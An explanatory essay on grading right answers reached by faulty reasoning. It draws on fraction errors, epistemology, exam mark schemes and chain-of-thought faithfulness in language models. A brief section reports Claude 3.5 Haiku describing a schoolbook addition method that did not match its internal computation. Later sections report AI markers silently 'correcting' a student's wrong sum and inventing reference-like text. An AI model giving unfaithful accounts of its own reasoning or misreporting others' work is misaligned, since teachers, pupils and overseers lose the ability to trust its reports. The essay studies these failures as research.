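# Right answers for wrong reasons: grading correct outcomes reached by bad reasoning

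## What it means to be right for the wrong reasons

A correct conclusion can come from reasoning that does not support it. Teachers see this when they mark exams, doctors see it when they review cases, and appeal judges see it in the rulings of lower courts. AI researchers see it in the written reasoning of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whoever grades the work has to decide whether to count the result, the reasoning, or both.

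Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 in each number, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, because 16 goes into 64 four times, but the method is invalid. The 6 in 16 means six units, the 6 in 64 means six tens, and striking out a digit does not divide a number by anything. The same method turns 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong because 2/3 equals 42/63. In fact, 26/63 cannot be simplified, since 26 and 63 have no common factor greater than 1.

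Algebra shows why the rule sometimes works. Call the digits of the top number *a* and *c*, and those of the bottom number *c* and *b*, so the fraction is (10*a* + *c*)/(10*c* + *b*). Striking out *c* leaves *a*/*b*. The two fractions are equal only when *b* = 10*ac*/(9*a* + *c*). For *a* = 1 and *c* = 6, this gives *b* = 4, which is 16/64. For *a* = 2 and *c* = 6, it gives *b* = 5, so 26/65 equals 2/5, but 26/63 does not equal 2/3. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four proper fractions with two-digit numbers for which the rule works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Excluding zeros, the pupil could apply her rule to 360 such fractions, so it works about once in ninety tries.

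Goldberg (2010), in *A pumping lemma for invalid reductions of fractions*, says that children often cancel shared digits where they should cancel shared factors. A right answer can stop people from checking the reasoning. Ekhad (2017), in *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations*, retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who "simplified" 64/16 to 4 in front of a class by striking out the sixes. A minute passed before one student objected. This is only an anecdote, but if Shapira had used the same method to write 26/63 = 2/3, the class would at least have had a wrong answer to notice.

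### Four combinations of answer and reasoning

Reasoning is sound when each step is valid and the steps together support the conclusion. An answer can be right or wrong whether the reasoning behind it is sound or unsound, and fraction problems include examples of all four combinations.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Divides the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16, writes 1/4 | Misreads 16/64 as 16/54, divides both by 2, writes 8/27 |
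| **Unsound reasoning** | Strikes the sixes from 16/64, writes 1/4 | Strikes the sixes from 26/63, writes 2/3 |

Outcome grading judges work only by whether its final result is correct or good. It gives full marks both to a pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing the top and bottom by 16 and to one who does it by striking out the sixes. Process grading judges whether the steps are sound.

Sound reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, for example when valid steps start from a mistake. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the arguments that language models write, lists several causes: a false premise, an out-of-date fact, a misunderstood question, or a slip in choosing the final option after the argument has reached the right one.

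Luck also affects the outcome of decisions made under uncertainty. The statistician Mark Otto draws the same grid for decisions in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026). A poker player who bets well and loses has suffered a "bad beat"; one who bets badly and wins has had "dumb luck". Otto thinks dumb luck is the most harmful, because the player learns from the win to make the bad bet again. Rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out is outcome bias, which poker players call "resulting". Someone who reads the fraction correctly and reasons soundly will always get the right answer, but a good bet often loses.

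Solutions in the bottom-left cell of the table reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company OpenAI, calls these false positives. The check on the answer came back positive, but the competence it was supposed to indicate was absent. The term extends naturally to a correct answer with no reasoning behind it, and to one whose stated reasoning did not produce it.

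### Three faults that people run together

"Wrong reasons" can mean that the written steps are invalid. Suppose a right triangle's two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, and the task is to find its perimeter. The working wrongly gives the longest side as 16 cm, which would make the perimeter 33 cm, but the next line adds 5, 12 and 13 to get the correct answer, 30 cm. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes slips of this kind in the output of language models, where the correct 13 appears later and the text never corrects the 16.

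It can also mean that the method is unreliable but happened to work this time. The standard example is a stopped clock, which Cambridge University Press' *knowing what knowing is* (2018) traces to a 1948 book by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Someone looks at a clock that stopped at 9:12, and the time happens to be 9:12. She reads the dial accurately and draws the conclusion anyone would, but the clock is right only twice a day, and it would have misled her ten minutes later.

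The written steps may also be valid but not be what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers traced the internal activity of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They found a mixture of calculation and something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the procedure that schools teach, which is to add the units, carry the one, and add the tens. That procedure is valid and gives 95, but it doesn't match what the researchers saw inside the model.

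Striking out the sixes is both invalid and unreliable, which is probably why people treat those two faults as one. The triangle example shows that they can occur separately, because its written working contains a false line, but whatever produced the 13 may well produce the right length for the next triangle too. A grader can find an invalid step by reading the working, but an unreliable method may leave no visible error there, so finding it requires setting more problems. Both checks can miss written steps that did not produce the answer, and catching those takes evidence from outside the text.

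### Why a lucky true belief is not knowledge

Philosophers have long argued about what a person needs, beyond a true belief, to know something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and feels sure, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does, so William was right, but he did not know that it would land tails. Philosophers agree on this unusually widely for their field. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* finds the same view in Russell in 1912, Marshall Swain in 1981 and Keith Lehrer in 1990.

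Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that adding a good reason to a true belief is not enough to make it knowledge. In one of his two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he had strong evidence for it, but he does not know it. He relied on the coins in Jones's pocket, and the coins that make his conclusion true are his own, which he has never counted.

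Smith's inference was valid, and his evidence was the kind people act on every day. But he relied on a false premise, and his conclusion was true only by luck. A grader who checked only whether each step followed from the one before would pass him.

The proposed repairs match the faults above fairly closely. One adds the condition that the believer must not have inferred the belief from anything false. That deals with Smith but fails on other cases. For example, a man mistakes a lifelike robot for a dog and believes there is a dog in the field, and he is right because a real dog is hidden from his view. He has arguably made no inference, so the condition doesn't rule out his belief. Reliabilists ask instead whether the process behind a belief tends to produce true beliefs, which reading a stopped clock does not. Philosophers also separate having good reasons from believing because of them.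 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ingrid, who has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and comes to believe the place is dangerous when a black cat crosses the street. If Ingrid later wrote out the evidence to defend her view, all of it could be correct even though none of it was why she held the view.

No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, and some philosophers doubt that a correct one exists. There is also a reasonable case that true belief is sometimes enough. To find out how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we would naturally count those who answer "Vienna", without asking why they believe it. Some philosophers conclude that "know" has a weaker sense that requires only true belief. Graders, too, sometimes need only the correct answer.

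### Chains of thought, and two ways to reward them

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of writing, usually to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, calls this stage pre-training. The next stage, post-training, often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, the developers' system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

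Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a typical chain for the triangle problem, the model identifies that the third side is missing, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, and it lets a grader assess the reasoning as well as the answer.

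Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models of the time (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave to hard physics questions. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. In 130 solutions the answer was right and the reasoning had no error. In 83 the answer was wrong, and in 24 the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, so roughly one in six correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

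A solution gets the label if its working contains any false claim, whether or not the answer depended on it, so the 24 can't all be assumed to be lucky guesses. Physicists and a separate panel of AI models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases. None of the 83 wrong answers came with error-free reasoning, largely because the labelling rule counts a false premise as an error.

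All of these labels describe the written reasoning, which may not reflect the computation behind the answer. The same network produces both the chain of thought and the answer, and its internal work is numerical and hidden from the reader. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, because an explanation can be fluent and convincing and still leave out the computations that influenced the output.

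Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into conditions. Each step should matter, so a step fails if it could be swapped for its opposite without changing the answer. The conclusion should depend on the reasoning given. The chain should disclose every important cause of the answer, though not every internal operation. The account of 36 + 59 fails this condition. They also list soundness, but not as a strict condition, since a model can itself reason badly. They are right, and this is a good reason to keep faithfulness and soundness separate. For example, a chain that accurately reports that the model struck out the sixes is faithful but unsound.

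Developers who want to reward good work have the same choice as an examiner. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it, for a problem *x* and an answer *y*, as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\}$$

which is 1 if an automatic checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. Training a model on rewards of this kind, in mathematics or programming for example, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A process reward scores the steps as well. In the textbook's version the reward for a solution of *n* steps is a plain sum,

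$$R_{\text{proc}}=r_1+r_2+\dots+r_n$$

where each *r* is the score for one step, judged in the light of the problem and the steps before it.

A model that simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes earns the same full outcome reward as one that divides the top and bottom by 16. A process reward can penalize the invalid step. Outcome rewards are easy to compute where a checker exists, but they don't show which step made the difference. Process rewards give more detailed feedback, but they take more work to collect because somebody has to judge the steps, and they are easier to exploit if the scoring is badly specified.

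Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They asked human annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right answer. They also reported errors behind correct answers separately from wrong answers, on the grounds that wrong answers are easy to filter out, while wrong steps behind a right answer are much harder to catch.

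Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, collecting about 800,000 labels, and trained a second model to predict whether each step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities. Five steps at 0.98 and one at 0.05 multiply to about 0.05, so a single bad step gives the whole solution a low score, whereas in a sum the five good steps would mostly make up for it.

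Either way, the score depends on what the model wrote. An annotator given the schoolbook working for 36 + 59 would mark every line correct.

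## What a correct answer reveals about the reasoning behind it

A grader often sees only the answer, but the answer is still evidence about the reasoning, because people who reason soundly usually get more questions right than people who don't. The grader can work out how strong that evidence is with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose 1,000 pupils answer the same question and 600 of them reason soundly. Of those 600, 95% get the right answer and the rest make a slip. The other 400 reason unsoundly, but 20% of them still get the right answer. That makes 570 correct answers from sound reasoning and 80 from unsound reasoning, which are false positives. The probability that a pupil who answered correctly reasoned soundly is therefore 570/650, or 88%.

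In general, let *s* be the share of pupils who reason soundly, *a* their success rate, and *g* the success rate of everyone else. A pupil is both sound and right with probability *sa*, and both unsound and right with probability (1 − *s*)*g*. Those two groups make up all the correct answers, so

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{correct})=\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)g}$$

The values in the example are invented, but the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled come out close to them, with *s* = 0.55, *g* = 0.22 and a probability of 84%. (Their *a* is 1, largely because of the strict labelling rule.)

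Asking more questions gives better evidence of how a pupil reasons. If she gets three right, and her successes are independent of one another, *a*³ and *g*³ replace *a* and *g* in the formula. About 514 of the 600 sound pupils will get all three right, but only about 3 of the 400 unsound ones will, so the probability that she reasons soundly is 99.4%.

### Flawed rules that usually work

Suppose the unsound pupils share a flawed rule that gives the right answer to 90% of the questions on the test. One correct answer then raises the probability of sound reasoning only from 60% to 61%, and three raise it only to 64%.

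Each correct answer multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by *a*/*g*, which was 4.75 in the first example and is 1.06 here. To be 99% confident that a pupil's reasoning is sound, the grader would need 78 correct answers in a row. Sound pupils get 5% of the questions wrong, so they would manage such a run only about 2% of the time. Unsound pupils get 10% wrong, so a single wrong answer halves the odds of sound reasoning, and it takes about thirteen correct answers to make up for it.

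Graders can learn much more about the reasoning by changing the kind of question than by asking more of the same kind. If a grader replaces one of the three familiar questions with one that the flawed rule gets right only 20% of the time, three correct answers imply an 89% probability that the reasoning is sound, instead of 64%. Reaching 89% with familiar questions alone would take 31 correct answers.

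Questions can look varied and still all suit the flawed rule. A pupil who strikes out the shared digit gets every answer right on a worksheet with 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Four correct answers on that worksheet lower the probability of sound reasoning from 60% to 55%, because a pupil who reasons soundly sometimes slips, while the rule never fails on these four fractions. The rule rarely works across all 360 fractions with a digit to strike out, so if the teacher picks one of those at random, a single correct answer raises the probability to 99.2%.

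The variety of the questions matters more than their number, but only if it includes questions on which the flawed rule and the sound method give different answers. Teachers who know the common flawed rules can choose such questions deliberately. Otherwise, they have to ask a wide range of questions and hope that some are of this kind.

The jump from 88% to 99.4% also assumed independence, meaning that among pupils of the same kind, sound or unsound, getting one question right doesn't make getting the next one right more likely. Near-identical questions break this assumption. If all three are the same sum with different names, a flawed rule that works on one works on all of them. The 80 lucky pupils then get all three right, and the probability of sound reasoning after three correct answers is about 87%.

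A mixture of flawed rules also breaks independence. Suppose 100 of the 400 unsound pupils have a rule that works 80% of the time and the other 300 always fail. The average is still 20%, and one correct answer still gives an 88% probability of sound reasoning. But every unsound pupil who gets the first question right has the better rule, and about 51 of them will get all three right, so three correct answers raise the probability only to 91%. Pupils also break independence when they copy from the same neighbour, see the paper in advance, or carry the answer to one part into the next.

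### Whether good reasoning adds anything to a right answer

All of this assumes that the grader has some reason to care how an answer was reached. The classic argument against caring is in Plato's *Meno*, here in W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation. Socrates observes that a man who knows the road to Larissa, a Greek town, can lead others there, and so can a man who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road it is. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always find the way, while the man with right opinion will only sometimes. Socrates replies that someone with the right opinion is right for as long as he holds it. Meno then wonders why anybody prizes knowledge more than right opinion.

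Socrates stipulates that the man's opinion is right for this journey, so Meno's objection, though a good one, applies only to other journeys, where the man may not be as lucky. The modern debate is still about whether to consider one answer or many.

The swamping problem is usually raised against reliabilists, who hold that a true belief needs a reliable source to count as knowledge. The problem is that the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, compares a reliable source to a reliable espresso machine. We value the machine because we value good espresso, but the espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. She argues that a true belief is likewise no better for having come from a reliable source. Kvanvig, in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, traces the difficulty to the fact that value isn't always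 additive, so adding one good thing to another need not make the combination better. In an earlier book he gave the example of a beautiful work of art, which gains nothing from also being likely to be beautiful. A marker who accepts the argument would say that 1/4 is the right answer to 16/64 and that a good method can't make it more right.

Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, use a lottery ticket to argue against Kvanvig's principle. They compare having $1,000 with having $1,000 and a ticket that has a 10% chance of winning another $1,000. The ticket adds value because the prize is a different $1,000, but the principle implies that it adds nothing, since a chance of money is valuable only because money is. The principle correctly rules out double counting, such as treating a certificate for gold in a bank vault as extra wealth, but it fails when the second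 good is separate from the first.

They think a reliable method resembles the ticket, because it makes further true beliefs more likely. In their version of the journey to Larissa, the driver faces two forks, and her satnav gives the correct direction at the first. If the satnav is reliable, it will probably be correct at the second too. If it was correct by chance, she may well go wrong there. She holds the same true belief at the first fork either way, but she is better off with the reliable satnav.

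Brown (2012), in *The Utility of Knowledge*, tests this reply with decision theory. Brown measures the value of information by how much it raises the number of true beliefs we should expect a person to have. Learning that someone used a reliable method can't raise that number if she has only one belief and we already know it is true, because the expected number is already one, but it can if she has two beliefs. In Brown's example, two students both got the first question right, one by a sound method and the other, for all the marker knows, by a lucky guess. The marker should expect the student who used the sound method to do better on the second question.

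In the earlier example where unsound pupils succeed 20% of the time, a pupil has an 86% chance of getting the next question right if the marker knows only that her first answer was right. That rises to 95% if the marker reads her working and finds it sound, and drops to 20% if he finds it unsound. With the flawed rule that works 90% of the time, the three figures are 93%, 95% and 90%. Goldman and Olsson's reply therefore implies that good reasoning has a lot of value when the flawed rule might fail on the next question, and very little when it probably won't.

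Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, thinks the reply misses the point. He accepts that a reliable coffee machine is worth more than an unreliable one, partly because of the coffee it will make in the future. But that is the value of the machine, and the problem was whether a cup of coffee is any better for having come from a reliable one. Olsson, in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, concedes that the belief itself may be no better, but says that the person's state of knowing is better because it indicates true beliefs to come. He imagines a traveller with three junctions ahead, whose local guide picks the right road at the first. A friend then points out that the guide was only guessing. The traveller is on the right road either way, but he would surely hesitate to take the guide along.

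For many graders, the reasoning behind an answer is what matters, although Pritchard seems right that good reasoning doesn't make a correct answer itself any better. An examiner who certifies a pupil is vouching for answers the pupil has not given yet. The answer alone is enough for someone who needs one fraction simplified and will never need another.

### One-off decisions

Goldman and Olsson's reply depends on four conditions. Problems of the same type must come up again, the method must still be available when they do, the person must be likely to use it again, and a method that is reliable in one case must be reliable in similar ones. They argue that all four normally hold and that this is enough, just as money is good to have even though people sometimes get killed for it. They accept that knowledge has no extra value of this kind where the conditions fail, as do Olsson, Tjøstheim and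 colleagues (2023) in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*.

A one-off decision doesn't meet the condition that the problem must recur. Pritchard mentions someone who knows that she will die in a few moments, and so will have no future beliefs for a reliable method to improve. Brown gives a harder case, in which two people, Dee and Dum, held exactly the same beliefs all their lives, all of them true. Dee used an impeccably reliable process and Dum consulted an astrologer. If only true belief matters, their lives were equally good, though Brown expects many readers to feel that Dee's was better. Goldman and Olsson's prediction of future success can't explain that feeling, because Dee and Dum are now dead and will form no more beliefs.

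Few decisions are one-off in this sense, though, because a person can use the same method again even if the problem never recurs. Suppose a woman tosses a coin to decide whether to give her brother a kidney, and the operation goes well. She will never face that choice again, but she will face other serious ones, such as whether to buy a house, and she may toss a coin for those too.

The swamping argument also assumes we know the answer is right, which we don't when the decision is still to be made. Brown explains swamping as a change in what we know. Before tasting two cups of coffee, we sensibly prefer the one from the reliable machine, but the preference disappears when we find that they taste the same, because "you don't need evidence of what you already know". So when someone has to judge a plan before it is carried out, sound reasoning matters even if nobody will ever make another plan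 like it and there is no second attempt to correct a mistake. In the first example, it meant a 95% chance of being right instead of 20%.

Plato's own answer, that knowledge is more stable than true opinion, also applies within a single journey. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which wandered off unless someone tied them down. True opinions do good while they stay, but they "run away out of the human soul" until we fasten them with reasoning about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* applies this to a traveller whose road seems at first to lead the wrong way. If he knows the road, he will probably keep going, but if he only has a lucky opinion, he may lose confidence and turn back. Olsson also counts this stability as a separate benefit of reliable belief. It matters for any decision that takes time to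 carry out, although someone who guessed the road correctly and stubbornly kept to it would also reach Larissa.

Some philosophers want to say that sound reasoning makes a decision better even when the decision is finished, is known to have turned out well, and came from a method that nobody will use again. Zagzebski's own solution is to treat believing as more like acting than like making coffee. We give people credit for good acts done from good motives, and she thinks a person can likewise earn credit for reaching the truth, especially out of love for it. Goldman prefers a psychological explanation that he and Olsson call value autonomization. People first value reliable methods because those methods usually lead to truth, and later come to value them for their own sake, much as they value a kind intention that achieves nothing. Goldman and Olsson admit that this idea has had no rigorous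 empirical test. Even if it is correct, it mainly explains why people think less of a lucky success, and a grader who cares only about results could accept it and still give the lucky decision full marks.

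## How examiners mark correct answers with faulty working

Maths examiners usually give credit for both the answer and the reasoning, so they need rules for scripts where only one is correct. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2F Foundation Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) contains one such set of rules. AQA is one of the boards that run GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Foundation is the easier of the two tiers.

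Examiners give method marks for a correct method that could lead to the right answer, even if the pupil then makes a mistake. In question 24, dealers sold 384,000 electric cars this year, 20% more than last year, and the pupil has to find last year's figure. The correct method is to divide by 1.2, which gives 320,000. A pupil who multiplies by 1.2 instead gets 460,800. She earns one mark out of three if the 1.2 is visible on the page, but none if she writes only 460,800.

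Examiners give accuracy marks for a correct result that follows from a correct method, though they don't always have to see the method. Independent marks don't depend on the method. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), which covers a more advanced certificate, gives the example of an independent mark for the centre of a circle. A pupil who uses the right method but writes (7, −4) instead of (−7, 4) doesn't get the mark.

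Examiners give follow-through marks for correct working after an earlier mistake. In question 15(b), pupils draw a graph of a bath that fills in 10 minutes, stays full for 20 minutes and then empties in 12. Many pupils kept the bath full until minute 20, instead of for 20 minutes. They lose the first mark but can still get the second by showing the bath empty at minute 32, 12 minutes after their own wrong time.

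### The benefit of the doubt

When an answer seems to come from an incorrect method, AQA tells examiners to penalize the pupil unless there is any doubt that she used one, in which case they must give her the benefit of it. AQA also normally gives full marks for a correct answer with no working, unless the question asked pupils to show how they got it.

In question 20(a) of AQA's *GCSE Mathematics Foundation Tier Paper 2 Calculator* (2024), Beth and Lynn spin the same biased coin. Beth spins it 125 times and gets heads on 0.32 of her spins, while Lynn spins it 80 times and gets heads on 0.35 of hers. Pupils must work out how many more heads Beth got. She got 125 × 0.32 = 40, Lynn got 80 × 0.35 = 28, and the difference is 12. Pupils get one method mark for either product and one accuracy mark for the 12.

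A pupil who writes just "40" gets the method mark, because the examiner assumes it came from 125 × 0.32. Another pupil who writes "80 × 0.5 = 40" loses the mark, though she would have got it by writing only the answer. She presumably treated the coin as fair and used the wrong girl's number of spins.

Neither of them has reached the final answer yet, but the same mistake can lead to a correct one. Suppose a pupil reasons that a fair coin would have given Lynn 40 heads, works out that Lynn got 28, and subtracts to get 12. The answer is right, but the pupil has worked out how far Lynn fell short of a fair coin, which has nothing to do with Beth. Under AQA's rules, the pupil should get the method mark for the 28 and presumably lose the accuracy mark, since the working clearly shows the mistake. If the pupil had written only "12", she would have got both marks.

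### When the question demands working

In question 6(c), three straight lines cross to make a triangle. One angle of the triangle is 86°, and the diagram gives a 47° angle outside the triangle, directly opposite another of its angles. Pupils have to name the type of triangle and show their working ("You must show your working").

Opposite angles are equal, so the angle inside the triangle is also 47°. The third angle is 180 − 47 − 86 = 47°, so two angles are equal and the triangle is isosceles. This gets three marks.

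Some pupils may instead write (180 − 86)/2 = 47 and conclude that the triangle is isosceles. Halving the remaining 94° assumes that the other two angles are equal, which is what the pupil was supposed to establish. The same argument would "prove" that every triangle with an 86° angle is isosceles. AQA gives this working no marks unless the pupil also states that the opposite angle is 47°. The exception makes sense because the two remaining angles average 47°, so if one is 47°, the other must be too.

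The zero given to another pupil looks harsher. She writes that 47 + 86 = 133 and 180 − 133 = 47, so the triangle is isosceles. Her calculations are correct, and she may well have known that opposite angles are equal, but she never says that one of the 47° angles is inside the triangle. A pupil who finds both angles properly but then calls the triangle scalene gets two marks out of three.

Only about a quarter of pupils justified the answer "isosceles" in AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2F* (2025), according to the examiners' report. The examiners add that pupils who didn't mark the angles on the diagram often struggled to communicate the key step. So some of the zero marks probably reflect poor explanation more than poor reasoning.

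In Question 19, pupils have to use Pythagoras' theorem to show that one side of a triangle is 0.8. The question gives them the answer, so writing 0.8 doesn't show that they can work it out. A pupil who writes 1.7² − 1.5² = 0.64 and then takes the square root gets both marks. A pupil who writes 1.7² − 1.5² = 0.64 = 0.8 gets at most one, because 0.64 doesn't equal 0.8.

The further mathematics guidance gives an example of the opposite treatment. Pupils solve an equation that becomes 2(8*d* − 3) = 5(3*d* − 7), with two method marks for the steps and an accuracy mark for the answer, −29. A pupil who writes only "−29" gets all three marks, because AQA treats the right answer as implying the method. If the question included the words "show that", "prove" or "You must show your working", the same script would score zero.

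### Why it can pay to write nothing

If the question doesn't ask for working, a pupil who reached the right answer by a bad method does better to leave the method out or cross it out. On the cover of its paper, AQA tells pupils to cross through any work they don't want marked. In its guidance for teachers, AQA describes a pupil who crossed out part of her working and gave a wrong answer, and comments that the right answer would have earned full marks.

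The incentive to hide working applies only in some cases, though. A pupil with a sound method should always show it, because she then loses one mark instead of two for a slip in 20(a). The pupil who compared Lynn with a fair coin is sure of one mark if she shows her working. If she hides it, she gets two marks for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so hiding it makes sense only if she thinks her answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Few pupils who doubt their method will be that confident in their answer.

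Pupils are most tempted to leave out their working when it would earn no marks. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes, or who copies 1/4 from her neighbour, loses nothing by writing only the answer. A correct answer without working is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct answer in general.

### The case for the lenient rule

AQA's mark scheme states the rule without giving reasons, but there are good ones. The first is reliability. If a pupil writes only "12", the examiner can't know how she got it. Two examiners would often disagree about her reasoning, but they would nearly always agree that 12 is correct.

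Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), of the education company Medly AI, provide some indirect evidence in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*. Medly had two examiners independently mark each of 32,534 answers to its mock GCSE papers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical marks, agreement was 0.84 in maths, 0.69 in the sciences and 0.65 in English. That fits the idea that definite answers make marking more consistent. But maths examiners award method marks too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the benefit-of-the-doubt rule. The English figure also comes from only eight questions.

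The rule also protects pupils who think in unusual ways or do the arithmetic in their heads. AQA tells examiners to credit any valid method, including ones that the mark scheme doesn't list. In question 26, a pupil who finds *x* = 8 by trial and improvement gets the same two method marks as one who solves the equation. In question 8, about a pictogram, examiners accept "10 × 8 = 80 + 8 + 8 = 96 + 4 = 100" for both method marks. The expressions joined by equals signs aren't all equal, but the pupil's method is clear.

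The invented class of 1,000 pupils also supports crediting bare answers. If nobody in it had shown any working, an examiner who refused to credit bare answers would have taken marks from about seven sound pupils for each lucky one. A real exam would have fewer sound pupils for each lucky one, because pupils with unsound reasoning are more likely to leave out their working, but the ratio could fall a good deal further before crediting bare answers did more harm than good.

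Giving credit for the answer alone is also faster, because an examiner can mark a bare "12" at a glance. But saving examiners' time can also be a reason for a stricter rule, as it is in New York.

### A stricter rule in New York

The New York State Education Department's *Regents High School Examination Algebra I Rating Guide* (2026) makes students responsible for showing how they got their answers. Teachers shouldn't have to search through "seemingly random calculations" to find the method. On most of the two-credit questions, a correct answer with correct work gets both credits, and a correct answer with no work gets one. A correct answer "obtained by an obviously incorrect procedure" gets none.

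| Script | AQA, question 20(a) | New York, most two-credit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound working | 2 | 2 |
| Right answer, no working | 2 | 1 |
| Right answer, clearly invalid working | 0, or 1 if one product is right | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right method with one slip | 1 | 1 |

In New York, a student who gives a correct answer with no work still scores higher than one who shows bad reasoning, but only by one credit. Students who reasoned soundly now lose credit if they don't show their work, and they lose more on longer questions. On question 35, which is worth six credits, a student who states the correct point (8, 14) with no work gets one credit.

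Half credit is too low if the mark is meant to reflect the chance that a student who showed no working reasoned well. In the invented class that chance was 88%, which would earn about 1.8 credits out of two, closer to AQA's mark than to New York's. The deduction makes more sense as a way to get students to write down their working. The penalty is fairer because the exam directions tell them to do so.

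The exam as a whole is less strict than this suggests. Its first 24 questions, worth 48 of the 82 credits, are multiple choice, so a student who picks the right answer gets full credit even if her reasoning was bad.

### How AI markers treat these scripts

Language models can now apply mark schemes about as consistently as people do. The best model Fox and colleagues tested on maths had an agreement score of 0.86 with the examiners, slightly above the examiners' 0.84 with each other. But correct answers with faulty working may be a small share of all scripts, so a model could mark them badly and still agree closely with examiners overall.

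In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write answers with deliberately flawed explanations and then judge whether what they had written fitted the description. After correcting for chance, the models' judgements matched the instructions at a rate of 0.79 when the answer was also wrong, but only 0.58 when it was right. A correct answer may make a bad explanation harder to spot. It may also make a properly bad explanation harder to write, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two effects.

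Studies of real student work have found undeserved leniency too. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used mainly GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model, to mark calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. Independent reviewers checked 3,851 of its evaluations and judged 11% incorrect. Apart from misreading handwriting, the model mainly erred by marking valid methods too harshly when its instructions didn't list them, and by giving too much credit to explanations that went through the familiar steps but contained faulty reasoning.

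*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports a similar weakness with model-written proofs. An AI grader with no reference solution or marking scheme overscored the weakest proofs by an average of 1.7 points out of seven. In 16 of the 20 largest disagreements with human graders, the proof was polished but had a fundamental logical error.

AI markers can also erase the evidence of bad working when they transcribe a page, before they start marking. One of the Irvine students had to find a limit whose value is 5, and ended with "3 + 2 = 6". When Yu and colleagues had the model transcribe the page three times, it once wrote "3 + 2 = 5", which turned a wrong answer into a right one. Telling the model not to correct errors mostly stopped this, but it still happened in under 2% of cases. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*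 (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes invented text resembling the reference solution, especially when the photo was blurry or rotated. The most accurate model in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, wrongly gave credit 2.5 times as often as it wrongly withheld it.

In other settings AI markers are stricter than people. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a model that often spotted real mistakes but penalized them more heavily than the teaching assistants did. The model also deducted marks for skipping steps that the course allowed students to omit. AQA is similarly strict with the pupil in 6(c) who never places the 47° inside the triangle, but it had told her to show her working.

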